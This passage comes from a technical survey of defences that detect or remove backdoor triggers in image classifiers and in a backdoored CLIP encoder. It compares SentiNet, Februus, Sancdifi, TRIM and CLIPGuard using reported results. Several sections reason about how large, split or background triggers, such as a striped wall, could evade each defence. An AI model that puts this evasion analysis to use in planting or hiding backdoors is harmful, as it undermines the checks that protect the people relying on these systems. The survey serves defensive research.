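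SentiNet then pastes the region onto 100 clean test pictures and counts how many the model now assigns to the suspicious class. A sticker that activates a backdoor will make the model classify most of them as "dog", while a wolf's ear will not. A large region can also change predictions by covering the objects in the test pictures, so SentiNet pastes the same shape again, filled with random noise, and records the model's average confidence. If confidence drops a lot, the region probably changed the predictions by covering the objects. SentiNet flags a picture when its region changes unusually many predictions compared with regions from clean pictures at the same level of confidence.

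| Model | Attack | Attacks that worked | Of those, detected | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Trigger in the bottom right corner | 368 of 400 | 365 | 1 of 400 |
| Traffic signs | Yellow flower on the sign | 134 of 145 | 114 | 19 of 145 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial patch, no backdoor | 338 of 400 | 333 | about 19 of 400 |

These are detection rates, and Chou and colleagues do not report an ASR or a clean accuracy with the defence in place. If the system rejects every picture SentiNet flags, the ASR falls from 92% for both models to 0.75% for faces and about 14% for signs. The system would also reject 13% of clean signs, which would be hard to accept in a car. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result for signs to a coarser map, with 12 cells on each side compared with 16 for faces. They suggest filling in the marked region and classifying the picture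 again instead of rejecting it, but they did not test this.

SentiNet's test with a real camera is the closest to a background trigger. The footage showed a banana, sometimes with a printed adversarial patch beside it. The patch fooled the unprotected model in all 541 frames that contained it. SentiNet caught the patch in 93.7% of those frames and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the 610 frames with only the banana.

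Chou and colleagues estimated that SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per picture, most of it for selective search. That is acceptable for a farm camera but too slow for a car. A partly transparent patch that covered more than about 35% of the picture could escape detection and still succeed 90% of the time. Triggers that work on only one picture, or that consist of scattered pieces, may also escape. SentiNet did much worse on the everyday objects that Wenger and colleagues used as triggers.

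### Februus: removing the region and painting over it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the most salient region from every picture, clean or not, and repairs the hole before classification. It is designed to always give an answer, because a self-driving car can't refuse to read a stop sign.

Februus draws a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and greys out the parts of the image where the map exceeds a threshold. Doan and colleagues found that greying out alone could lower accuracy by up to 10%, so they trained a generator to inpaint the removed region. It is trained against two networks that distinguish its results from real photographs, one using the whole picture and the other only the repaired part. This training uses clean pictures but no labels. Doan and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset, so that Februus removed as much as possible while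 lowering accuracy on clean test pictures by less than 2%.

They tested it with a flower on CIFAR-10 photographs, a Post-it note on German traffic signs, a flower on Belgian traffic signs, and a flag on a T-shirt or a tattoo on a face in VGGFace2, a face recognition dataset. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered pictures after |
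|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.25 | 90.79 | 90.18 | 90.08 |
| German signs | 100 | 0.00 | 96.78 | 95.13 | 96.64 |
| Belgian signs | 100 | 0.12 | 97.04 | 95.60 | 96.98 |
| Faces | 100 | 0.00 | 91.86 | 91.79 | 91.78 |

These results are far better than those of any object cut-out with a flat fill. They also cover triggers that a cut-out would keep because they are on the object itself, such as the flower in the middle of the Belgian signs and the tattoo on the face.

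For both kinds of traffic sign, accuracy after the defence was about 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points higher on triggered pictures than on clean ones. One would expect this from removing the most salient region. On a triggered sign, Februus removes the note or flower and leaves most of the sign intact, whereas on a clean sign it removes part of the sign itself, often presumably the part that distinguishes it from other signs. The loss is small because the region is small and the rest of the sign usually contains enough information to identify it.

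Images with larger triggers are harder to repair. Accuracy began to fall once the Post-it note covered more than about 14% of a German traffic sign picture. When the note covered a quarter of the picture, accuracy fell to 80.61%, although the ASR after the defence was still only 1.93%. Splitting the trigger into separate pieces made little difference, with an ASR of 0.32%.

Februus was less effective against a backdoor that responded only to some people. Doan and colleagues trained a face model in which the trigger worked for 50 of the 170 people. Februus reduced the ASR from 97.95% to 15.24%, and accuracy on the triggered pictures was 83.61%. They do not explain why the attack still succeeded this often. One possibility is that the model has to recognise the face before it can respond to the trigger, so the map marks both and gives the trigger less weight.

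Februus adds only 6 to 30 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary graphics card, but it needs an inpainting network trained on similar pictures and access to the classifier's internals.

### Sancdifi: noise instead of a hole

Sancdifi, May and colleagues' method, doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. It uses RISE to make the saliency map and a diffusion model to repair the picture. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little of the noise at each of many steps. If a defender adds noise to a photograph until fine details disappear and then uses the model to remove the noise, the result usually resembles the original. A small trigger tends not to come back, because the model wasn't trained on pictures containing it.

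The more noise the defender adds, the less of the animal survives too. May and colleagues therefore put the heavy noise only where the trigger is likely to be. Sancdifi takes the five classes with the highest scores and draws a RISE map for each, using 2,000 partly hidden copies of the picture. In each map it selects the top 5% of pixels. The mask A is 0 for a pixel in any of the five selections and 1 everywhere else, so the selected region covers between 5% and 25% of the picture. The noisy picture is

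x_t = A·x + (1 − A)·z

where x is the original picture and z is a copy with t steps of noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. At each step Sancdifi puts the original pixels back wherever A is 1, so they guide the repair. Afterwards it reverses the mask and repeats the process on the rest of the picture with less noise. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, t was 300 of a possible 1,000 steps for the salient region and 100 for the rest.

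Using five classes makes the mask more likely to cover the whole trigger, but it also exposes more of the animal to heavy noise. In the farm example, the map for "dog" should mark the sticker and the map for "wolf" should mark the wolf.

May and colleagues report how much each defence lowers clean accuracy, not the accuracy itself. The table gives that drop in percentage points, followed by the ASR in percent. All results are for a ResNet-50 with a 3 by 3 pixel trigger, for which the ASR was 100% without a defence. "Shrinking" is the method of Li and colleagues described earlier. Fine-pruning removes neurons from the model and retrains it.

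| Dataset | Sancdifi | Februus | Shrinking | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 / 12 | 13 / 11 | 1 / 11 | −1 / 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 1 | not tested | 7 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
| TinyImageNet | 7 / 3 | not tested | 16 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

Most of an ASR of 11 or 12% on CIFAR-10 is probably not due to the backdoor, even though the figure looks high for a defended model. Several unrelated defences get the ASR down to about 11% on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and to 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100, but no lower. Counting pictures that already belonged to the target class would produce this pattern.

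The size of the loss in clean accuracy is less certain. In the table, Sancdifi loses 10 points on CIFAR-100, but in another experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, it loses 18. With a vision transformer, it loses 17. On this evidence, Sancdifi is no better overall against a small patch than shrinking the picture by a few pixels, at least with a ResNet-50. But shrinking failed with the other networks, leaving an ASR of 67% with the vision transformer, while Sancdifi kept it at 1%.

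The saliency mask helps preserve clean accuracy. When May and colleagues applied 300 steps of noise to whole CIFAR-100 pictures, clean accuracy fell by 47 points. The mask made less difference on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 9 points without it and 2 points with it.

They also tried triggers that have no small region to remove. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in the same format.

| Trigger | Sancdifi | Februus |
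|---|---|---|
| Slight warping of the whole picture | 5 / 1 | 36 / 74 |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | 3 / 11 | 2 / 88 |
| Pattern designed to excite chosen neurons | 5 / 35 | 8 / 100 |

Februus's failure on the first two makes sense, because it leaves most of the picture unchanged. The 100% in the last row is surprising, because the same kind of attack produced the trigger in the SentiNet face experiment, where Grad-CAM found it almost every time. The difference may come from the model or the tiny pictures.

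The saliency map contributes little to Sancdifi's success against the faint pattern. This trigger is spread over the whole picture, and the defence works against it mainly by degrading everything a little. On CIFAR-100, the ASR was 84% when May and colleagues left out the second, weaker round of noise. It fell to 20% with 100 steps in that round and to 3% with 150, but the longer setting raised the loss of clean accuracy from 5 to 15 points.

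Sancdifi is also likely to be slow, because it runs the classifier 2,000 times and the diffusion model for 400 steps on each small image. The diffusion model should also match the data. When May and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet for CIFAR-100, the loss of accuracy on clean images grew to 24 points.

### A later comparison, and masks without saliency maps

Februus had lower clean accuracy in a later test than Doan and colleagues reported. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran it on faces with several patch triggers. Because their networks were larger, they replaced Grad-CAM with two newer versions, XGradCAM and GradCAM++. Accuracy on clean faces fell from 95.5% to 65.5% with one version and 63.1% with the other, but accuracy on triggered faces was about 89%.

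This is a clear example of the keep-or-remove problem. Februus removed the trigger when there was one and left the person recognisable, but on images without a trigger it removed part of the face and filled the gap with generic features. Doan and colleagues lost less than a tenth of a point on the same dataset, but they had tuned the threshold for their own model. The two experiments also used different networks and triggers, so the later one isn't a strict replication.

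Sun and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the classifier's predicted labels, not its scores or a saliency map. It uses a masked autoencoder, which divides the image into 14 by 14 squares and can restore the general content even when 75% of them are hidden.

The method hides squares at random, restores them, and gives each square two scores. The first is high if the restored square looks different from the original. A sticker on a fence, for example, is unlikely to reappear, because nothing around it suggests a sticker. The second is high if hiding the square tends to change the classifier's answer. Both scores are noisy, so the method then tests connected groups of suspicious squares, on the assumption that triggers are usually in one piece. If hiding a group changes the answer, the method raises the scores of its squares. Finally, it hides the highest-scoring squares, up to about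 a quarter of the picture, and fills them in with the autoencoder.

The table shows accuracy on triggered pictures, in percent, averaged over several patch triggers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | German signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Februus with XGradCAM | 87.0 | 50.9 | 89.5 |
| Februus with GradCAM++ | 91.0 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| Masked autoencoder (large version) | 91.1 | 96.0 | 91.8 |

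On the traffic signs, the ASR after Februus was 38.0% with XGradCAM and 14.6% with GradCAM++, compared with 0% in Doan and colleagues' own test. The choice of map evidently matters a great deal, and it also affected the results for triggers made of irregular coloured curves that differed from picture to picture. On CIFAR-10, these triggers had an ASR of 68.1% after one version of Februus and 35.9% after the other, compared with between 10 and 13% after the masked autoencoder.

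With the masked autoencoder, clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 and the German signs, but on larger photographs it fell from 89.5% to 83.9% with 10 ImageNet classes and from 82.3% to 69.5% with 100. In the 100-class test, accuracy was again higher on triggered pictures, at 73.9%. The likely reason is that on a clean photograph, the squares whose removal changes the answer are the ones that show the object. With 100 classes, some of them similar, hiding part of a dog can easily change the answer to another breed.

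So this method also tends to damage the object when there is no trigger. But its first score has some independence from the suspect classifier, because it only compares the picture with the autoencoder's restoration. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the method for local triggers, not ones that cover the whole picture.

### When the map covers only part of the trigger

A defence that removes the marked region also depends on how much of the trigger the map covers. Suppose the farm's sticker spans three cells of a Grad-CAM map, with values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 removes only the middle third of the sticker, and what remains may still activate the backdoor. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 removes the whole sticker, but it would also remove more of the wolf from a clean picture.

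Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) criticise Februus in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*. They argue that no fixed threshold suits triggers of different sizes, and that Grad-CAM doesn't always capture the whole of an influential object. They support the second point by citing earlier work, so it is better to treat it as a plausible warning than as a measured failure rate.

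Their own method uses Grad-CAM only to narrow the search. It draws a rectangle around everything above 0.7, enlarges it, and searches inside it for the smallest region that strongly influences the prediction. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters a set of candidate regions and keeps the better ones. As in SentiNet, the method then pastes the region onto clean pictures to see whether their predictions change. If they do, the defender can use the extracted trigger to retrain the model to ignore it. Because only suspicious pictures need treatment, the model should lose little accuracy on clean ones.

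The accuracy of saliency maps is easier to measure on triggers than on other image features. With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows for certain which pixels led to a prediction, so there is nothing to compare the map with. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), avoids this problem by planting a backdoor, so that both the cause of the prediction (the trigger) and its location are known.

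The benchmark computes a saliency map for a triggered picture, then replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean picture. If the map is good, a few replacements should undo the attack. Yang and colleagues prefer this to filling the region with black or noise, which can itself change the prediction.

This is close to what Februus would do if its inpainting were perfect. A defender could use the same test to tell apart the two ways Februus can fail. If the attack still works with the original pixels restored, the map missed part of the trigger. If the attack stops but the model's answer is still wrong with ordinary inpainting, the inpainting caused the error.

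A map can also explain the prediction accurately and still be a poor guide to what to remove. If either half of a sticker is enough to activate the backdoor, removing only the half ranked higher on the map will not stop the attack. The defender then has to draw a new map and repeat the process. Separately, attackers can try to alter the map itself.

### Striped walls and altered backgrounds

All these defences work best if the trigger is compact and strong enough to dominate the map. SentiNet and the evolutionary search also need the trigger to have the same effect on other pictures. Februus, Sancdifi and the masked autoencoder do not, because they treat each picture separately.

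A natural trigger, such as the striped wall that turned cars into birds, is usually not compact. If the wall fills half the picture, it will probably hide the object in any test picture SentiNet pastes it onto. Noise of the same shape would also hide the object, so SentiNet would classify the wall as a large but harmless region. If Februus removes the most salient part of the wall, the inpainting network may fill the gap with more stripes, based on the rest of the wall. The masked autoencoder might do the same, and its first score would then be low because the restored stripes would match the original.

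Sancdifi applies heavy noise to at most a quarter of the picture, so much of the wall would get only the weaker treatment. Noise also removes fine detail before it removes broad shapes such as wide stripes. Walls, unlike artificial patches, may also be common in the diffusion model's training images, so the model could restore them faithfully.

The striped wall may not be a strong or reusable trigger either. The natural triggers that Wenger and colleagues tested failed fairly often, which suggests that the object still has considerable influence, so the saliency map may be divided between the object and the trigger. The attacker taught the model to mislabel only cars, so the wall may have no effect when SentiNet pastes it onto a picture of a dog.

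Nikulins and colleagues changed the black background pixels of brain scans from 0 to 1. This trigger is strong and should work on any healthy scan, but it covers the whole background, so removing the most salient part leaves much of it in place.

Adding noise to the whole scan would almost certainly erase a difference of one brightness level. But a diffusion model is unlikely to restore every background pixel to exactly 0. If it left some 1s and 2s, the defence might activate the backdoor on unaltered healthy scans. The cut-out described earlier, with a fill of 0, would avoid this and wouldn't require a saliency map.

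## Segmenting the image and testing each region: TRIM and CLIPGuard

A saliency map computed from the suspect classifier can miss part of a trigger or include the object as well. TRIM and CLIPGuard, two defences from 2026, divide the image into regions using SAM, which is independent of the classifier. They remove regions one at a time and check how the model responds. A region is suspicious if removing it changes the prediction, but removing the object also changes the prediction, so the defence needs a way to exclude the object. TRIM never tests large regions, which means it could also miss a large trigger.

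### How TRIM tests a region

TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches*, needs only the classifier's predicted label, so a defender can use it on a model accessed through a web interface. SAM first proposes regions. TRIM discards very small regions and those that lie largely inside another, and merges those that overlap heavily. It also skips every region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, assuming it is the main object or the dominant part of the scene.

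TRIM then inpaints each remaining region separately. Let f(x) be the label for the original picture and x_i the picture with only region i painted over. The test is

d_i = 1 if f(x_i) ≠ f(x), and d_i = 0 otherwise

TRIM merges all the regions with d_i = 1 into one mask, inpaints the masked area in the original picture, and gives the result to the classifier for the final answer. It inpaints larger photographs with Stable Diffusion, a generative model, and small ones with an older algorithm that fills each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

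To save time, TRIM remembers the regions it has tested. A separate ResNet-18 turns each region into a feature vector z, and TRIM compares two regions by

similarity = exp(−γ‖z_i − z_j‖²)

where γ is a constant. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If a new region has a similarity above 0.9 to an earlier one, TRIM can reuse the earlier verdict without inpainting anything.

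### One photograph with five regions

Suppose the farm's backdoored classifier receives the photograph of a wolf in front of the stickered fence and outputs "dog". SAM divides the picture into five regions:

| Region | Share of picture | Tested? | Output without the region | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 38% | No, too large | – | – |
| Wolf | 30% | No, too large | – | – |
| Fence | 24% | Yes | "Dog" | 0 |
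| Bucket | 5% | Yes | "Dog" | 0 |
| Sticker | 3% | Yes | "Wolf" | 1 |

TRIM flags only the sticker and paints fence over it, and the classifier outputs "wolf". Removing the fence or the bucket leaves the output as "dog" because the sticker is still there. *Beyond Small Patches* gives a real example, in which a yellow square made a classifier label a cassette player as a tench, a fish. Removing the player's door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and three other items didn't change the label, but removing the square corrected it.

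Clean pictures are harder because no single region determines the classifier's answer. For example, a classifier might score a clean photograph of a wolf-like dog next to a kennel as 55% "dog" and 40% "wolf", partly because of the kennel.

| Region | Share of picture | Tested? | Output without the region | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 38% | No, too large | – | – |
| Dog | 30% | No, too large | – | – |
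| Kennel | 17% | Yes | "Wolf" | 1 |
| Fence | 12% | Yes | "Dog" | 0 |
| Bucket | 3% | Yes | "Dog" | 0 |

Without the kennel, "dog" falls to 45% and "wolf" rises to 50%. TRIM therefore treats the kennel as a trigger, paints over it, and returns the wrong answer for a picture the classifier had got right.

This kind of error follows from the test. If the classifier is right about a clean picture, TRIM can only flag a region whose removal makes the answer wrong. When it flags just one region, the final picture is the same as the test picture, apart from any randomness in the inpainting, so the final answer is wrong too. Each such false flag should therefore cost one correct answer. The figures for four less common kinds of trigger fit this fairly well:

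| Trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean pictures flagged (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate patches | 91.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| One trigger split into scattered pieces | 88.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Pattern computed for each picture (input-aware) | 98.1 | 16.3 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Visible objects that suit the scene | 91.6 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.4 |

The last row is for ImageNet-10, a set of 13,394 photographs in ten classes, and the others are for CIFAR-10. Each ImageNet-10 picture has about 50 regions, which makes false flags hard to avoid. Even if removing a harmless region changed the answer only once in a thousand tests, TRIM would flag about 5% of clean pictures.

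A false flag can also affect later pictures. Once the kennel is in the cache of triggers, TRIM may erase similar kennels without testing them. In one set of tests, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%, probably because many more harmless regions then matched a cached trigger.

TRIM did worst against the input-aware attack, leaving an ASR of 16.3%. Abbasi and colleagues list input-aware triggers among the known ways to evade defences that work on incoming images. TRIM's cache also helps little against these triggers, because the pattern differs from image to image.

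### Results against small patches

The main comparison used a ResNet-50 with 10% of its training images poisoned and triggers of 3 by 3 pixels. Each cell gives clean accuracy and ASR, in that order, as percentages. ShrinkPad is the shrinking method of Li and colleagues described earlier. ZIP alters the whole picture and restores it with a diffusion model. FLARE's title describes it as a method for cleaning datasets, though *Beyond Small Patches* groups it with defences that check incoming pictures.

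| Dataset and trigger | No defence | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FLARE | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain patch | 91.3 / 97.2 | 70.4 / 7.4 | 78.8 / 5.6 | 82.3 / 12.1 | 87.2 / 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 91.0 / 100.0 | 41.7 / 7.1 | 82.5 / 3.6 | 72.2 / 17.8 | 87.9 / 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated physical patch | 93.7 / 100.0 | 86.1 / 10.1 | 77.3 / 23.7 | 73.3 / 17.9 | 84.5 / 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 92.0 / 99.0 | 85.1 / 9.1 | 80.1 / 88.2 | 57.1 / 11.3 | 82.5 / 1.2 |
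| CIFAR-10, varying patch | 91.4 / 93.5 | 83.4 / 10.3 | 82.1 / 55.1 | 67.1 / 34.0 | 87.0 / 3.6 |
| ImageNet-10, plain patch | 85.1 / 96.0 | 72.2 / 8.4 | 67.7 / 13.2 | 81.2 / 19.5 | 78.7 / 6.0 |
| ImageNet-10, blended | 83.3 / 100.0 | 65.0 / 19.5 | 63.2 / 88.1 | 68.1 / 20.0 | 77.1 / 6.1 |
| ImageNet-10, simulated physical patch | 79.8 / 88.6 | 77.1 / 76.2 | 61.2 / 20.0 | 16.3 / 6.4 | 78.4 / 5.2 |
| ImageNet-10, clean-label | 75.2 / 97.2 | 37.9 / 77.8 | 54.2 / 81.4 | 53.1 / 9.6 | 71.5 / 2.1 |
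| ImageNet-10, varying patch | 84.6 / 10.5 | 62.8 / 10.1 | 61.3 / 10.3 | 81.7 / 12.2 | 78.4 / 5.9 |

TRIM had the lowest ASR in nine of the ten cases. On average it lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on ImageNet-10. The paper's abstract reports an ASR "as low as 1.16%" and clean accuracy of up to 87.87%, but these come from different attacks. Clean accuracy was 82.5% for the first attack, and the ASR was 6.1% for the second.

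The varying patch on ImageNet-10 had an ASR of 10.5% without any defence, about what chance would give with ten classes, so either that attack never worked or the figure is a misprint. The results for ShrinkPad also look odd. Shrinking clean pictures should reduce accuracy by about the same amount whatever the attack, since the five CIFAR-10 models started with similar accuracy, yet accuracy after shrinking ranged from 41.7% to 86.1%. Li and colleagues lost at most 4.3 points with the same idea. The gap between TRIM and its rivals may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. The comparison also leaves out Februus, the earlier defence that removes and inpaints a salient region.

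TRIM also did well when the attacker had other aims. On CIFAR-10 the average ASR was 4.6% when each class had its own wrong target and 4.0% when any wrong answer counted as a success. But in one test of the second kind, clean accuracy fell by 13 points. Across MNIST, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, the ASR after TRIM was between 0.2% and 10.1%. Of these four datasets, the traffic signs had the largest loss of accuracy, from 97.0% to 87.8% with the simulated physical patch.

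With 7 by 7 pixel patches on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell to 1.1%, but clean accuracy with the plain patch rose from 82.3% to 87.2%. TRIM can only raise clean accuracy by correcting wrong answers, and nothing in the test favours right answers. Removing a distracting item might sometimes help, but a gain of almost five points is hard to explain that way.

TRIM can also correct mistakes that have nothing to do with a backdoor, because it tests whether a region influences the answer, not whether an attacker put it there. In one example, a blank sticky note led a model to label a fire extinguisher as a car, and removing the note restored the right answer.

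### Running cost

With SAM and Stable Diffusion, TRIM takes about 7 seconds per ImageNet-10 picture. SAM accounts for 0.53 seconds of this and needs 7 GB of graphics memory, while a lighter version, MobileSAM, takes 0.022 seconds and needs 0.08 GB. *Beyond Small Patches* reports 5.87 seconds per reconstruction with Stable Diffusion and 0.02 seconds with the simpler algorithm. The 5.87 seconds probably covers all the regions in a picture, because 50 regions at 5.87 seconds each would take almost five minutes.

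The cache helps more as TRIM processes more pictures. After 1,000 pictures, only 10% of CIFAR-10 regions and 28% of ImageNet-10 regions still needed inpainting. The cache might help even more with a fixed farm camera, which records the same fence and grass every day. Seven seconds would be acceptable on a farm, but a car would need the faster components, and the main ImageNet-10 results used the slower ones.

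### The exemption for large regions

The next table shows the effect of letting TRIM test larger regions. TRIM skips any region that covers a larger share of the picture than the limit. The artefact ratio is the percentage of clean pictures with visible damage, and the ASR is also a percentage.

| Limit | CIFAR-10: regions | Artefacts | ASR | ImageNet-10: regions | Artefacts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
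| 10% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| 20% | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 52.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 54.7 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 70% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 55.8 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 100% | 6.4 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 57.3 | 4.5 | 10.6 |

The default limit is 25%, where the ASR is near its lowest. The ASR rises again above 30%, which is surprising because testing more regions should find more triggers. A likely reason is that some large regions contain both the trigger and much of the object. Removing such a region changes the classifier's answer, so TRIM flags it and paints over both. The classifier then has little information left, and with ten classes a random guess would be the attacker's class about one time in ten.

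The rise in ASR at low limits matters more for background triggers. A 3 by 3 patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a limit of 10% should not exclude it. Yet the ASR was 7.5% at that limit and 2.1% at 20%. If the patches were the same size as in the main comparison, SAM must sometimes have put the patch inside a region more than ten times as large. The same could happen with the sticker on the farm's fence. If SAM treats the fence and sticker as one region that fills a third of the picture, TRIM will never test the sticker.

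TRIM's rule about regions inside other regions could have the same effect by discarding the sticker's own mask. But the rule can't be very strict, because in one example TRIM tested each letter on a stop sign separately.

Raising the limit is not a solution, because clean accuracy then falls sharply. *Beyond Small Patches* also reports tests in which the "segmentation ratio" ranges from 0.15 to 0.75. It describes this ratio as the proportion of regions selected for purification, but the number of regions per picture is close to that in the table above, so the ratio is probably the same limit or a very similar one. Clean accuracy was 79.1% without a defence. With TRIM it was 78.5% at a ratio of 0.15, 62.0% at 0.35 and 38.2% at 0.50, probably because TRIM had begun to test and erase the main objects. The artefact ratio hardly reflects this, since replacing a dog with neatly inpainted lawn leaves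 no visible flaw.

The exemption assumes that the main object is large, which is not always true. If a distant wolf covers 5% of a photograph, TRIM will test it and paint it out because the answer changes without it.

### When the trigger is the background

A trigger that covers more than a quarter of the picture falls under the exemption, but *Beyond Small Patches* does not test one that large. The largest patch with a stated size, 7 by 7 pixels on CIFAR-10, covers about 5% of the picture. The blended trigger in the main comparison is also small, although blended attacks can cover a whole picture. We can infer fairly safely from TRIM's method, though not from these experiments, that it would fail against a trigger such as a striped wall.

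Suppose a striped wall behind a car fills half the picture and makes the classifier output "bird". If SAM returns the wall as one region, TRIM skips it and the ASR doesn't change. If SAM returns each stripe as its own region, TRIM tests them one at a time, but the remaining stripes still make the classifier output "bird", so every d_i is 0. In the brain scans whose black background had been changed from 0 to 1, the background would probably be one large region, which TRIM would also skip.

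Two copies of a small sticker could work the same way. When TRIM removes one, the other still produces "dog", so neither fails the test. *Beyond Small Patches* acknowledges that TRIM can miss triggers that have no measurable effect individually. The cache may help if one of the stickers appeared alone in an earlier picture.

The low ASR with two patches does not settle this. In the one two-patch example the paper describes in detail, the patches had different target classes. One changed the predicted speed limit from 30 km/h to 50, and the other changed it to 80. Removing the stronger patch therefore changed the prediction from one wrong speed to the other, which is enough for TRIM to flag it. If both patches had the same target class, the prediction might not have changed.

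With a mask of the main object, the farm could exempt the animal, whatever its size, and test everything else at once. This would use the object cut-out as a test instead of applying it to every picture. A wall or an altered black background would no longer be exempt because of its size. But the ImageNet-9 experiments suggest that many clean pictures would also fail the test, because classifiers often change their predictions when the background changes. Using a mask would also bring back the problem of choosing the right object.

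### CLIPGuard: finding sensitive areas first

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes CLIPGuard, which comes from the same two researchers as TRIM and protects CLIP's image encoder. CLIPGuard measures changes in the image's feature vector, or embedding, rather than checking whether the label changes. Unlike TRIM, it therefore needs access to the embedding.

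CLIPGuard lays a grid over the picture, for example 8 by 8 cells, and masks one cell at a time. If e_0 is the embedding of the original picture and e_i the embedding with cell i masked, the shift is

Δ_i = ‖e_i − e_0‖

A large shift means that the encoder depends heavily on that cell. CLIPGuard runs SAM only in the cells above a threshold, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy estimate reduces the segmentation work by 60 to 90%. It then inpaints each segment s found there and gives it a score:

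score(s) = α·Δe_s + β·ΔSim_s

Here Δe_s is how much the embedding shifts when the segment is removed, and ΔSim_s is the average drop in similarity between the image and the class names that CLIP had ranked highest. α and β are weights. If the score is above a second threshold, CLIPGuard keeps the segment inpainted.

Removing the sticker from the farm picture should move the embedding a long way and make it less similar to "a photo of a dog". But removing a dog from a clean picture should do the same. CLIPGuard doesn't exempt large regions, so it relies on the second threshold alone to separate triggers from objects. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy present the method as needing no clean validation data, but they also say the first threshold depends on the dataset, so a defender presumably needs some typical pictures to set it.

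The tests of CLIPGuard used a version of CLIP that had been backdoored by fine-tuning it on data in which 10% of the images were poisoned. The pictures came from STL-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The standard attacks are the first four types in the TRIM comparison. The newer ones are BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger for CLIP; SCAM, which writes a misleading word in the scene; and TrojVQA, which targets models that answer questions about pictures. The table shows average clean accuracy and then ASR, both in percent. The four rival defences need more access than CLIPGuard does, such as access to training data or the model's internals.

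| Images and attacks | No defence | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | ABD | CLIPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, standard | 90.0 / 98.4 | 80.3 / 50.5 | 83.4 / 24.2 | 76.4 / 35.7 | 78.6 / 23.5 | 84.0 / 3.2 |
| STL-10, newer | 88.9 / 96.6 | 80.3 / 71.2 | 81.7 / 33.6 | 80.3 / 45.3 | 78.2 / 43.5 | 83.4 / 3.5 |
| ImageNet subset, standard | 58.3 / 98.1 | 53.4 / 41.2 | 54.0 / 19.3 | 52.3 / 27.1 | 51.6 / 19.6 | 54.7 / 4.2 |
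| ImageNet subset, newer | 58.1 / 97.4 | 54.9 / 72.7 | 55.0 / 27.6 | 52.3 / 47.1 | 53.1 / 44.8 | 55.0 / 3.2 |

CLIPGuard's average ASR was far lower than any rival's, but it reduced clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points. PAR did better against the blended trigger on the ImageNet subset, with an ASR of 2.1% compared with 5.9% for CLIPGuard.

CLIP scored only 58% on the ImageNet subset, which is puzzlingly low for ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 without a defence averaged 81.6% on the subset used to test TRIM, which has the same number of photographs. The clean accuracy for the simulated physical patch is also listed as 52.4% in one comparison and 58.4% in another, although the ASR is the same in both. Such discrepancies are too small to explain the fall in ASR, but small differences in clean accuracy between the defences may mean little.

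The grid makes CLIPGuard faster, and the ASR is noticeably higher only with the coarsest one, 4 by 4. These results appear to be for the written-word trigger:

| Grid | STL-10: seconds | ASR (%) | ImageNet subset: seconds | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.09 | 8.8 | 0.54 | 10.9 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.16 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.18 | 5.1 | 1.62 | 3.1 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.23 | 5.2 | 6.87 | 4.6 |
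| No grid, whole picture segmented | 2.98 | 5.1 | 8.04 | 5.1 |

The grid is probably a weakness against a trigger that fills the background. If a striped wall covers half the picture, it occupies about 32 of the 64 cells. Masking one of them leaves the other 31 visible, so the embedding should barely change, and CLIPGuard may never segment the wall. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test such a trigger. Their blended attack is a partly transparent overlay, but they don't give its size. If it covered the whole picture, CLIPGuard's success against it would be evidence against this reasoning.

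### Masking more and more of the picture

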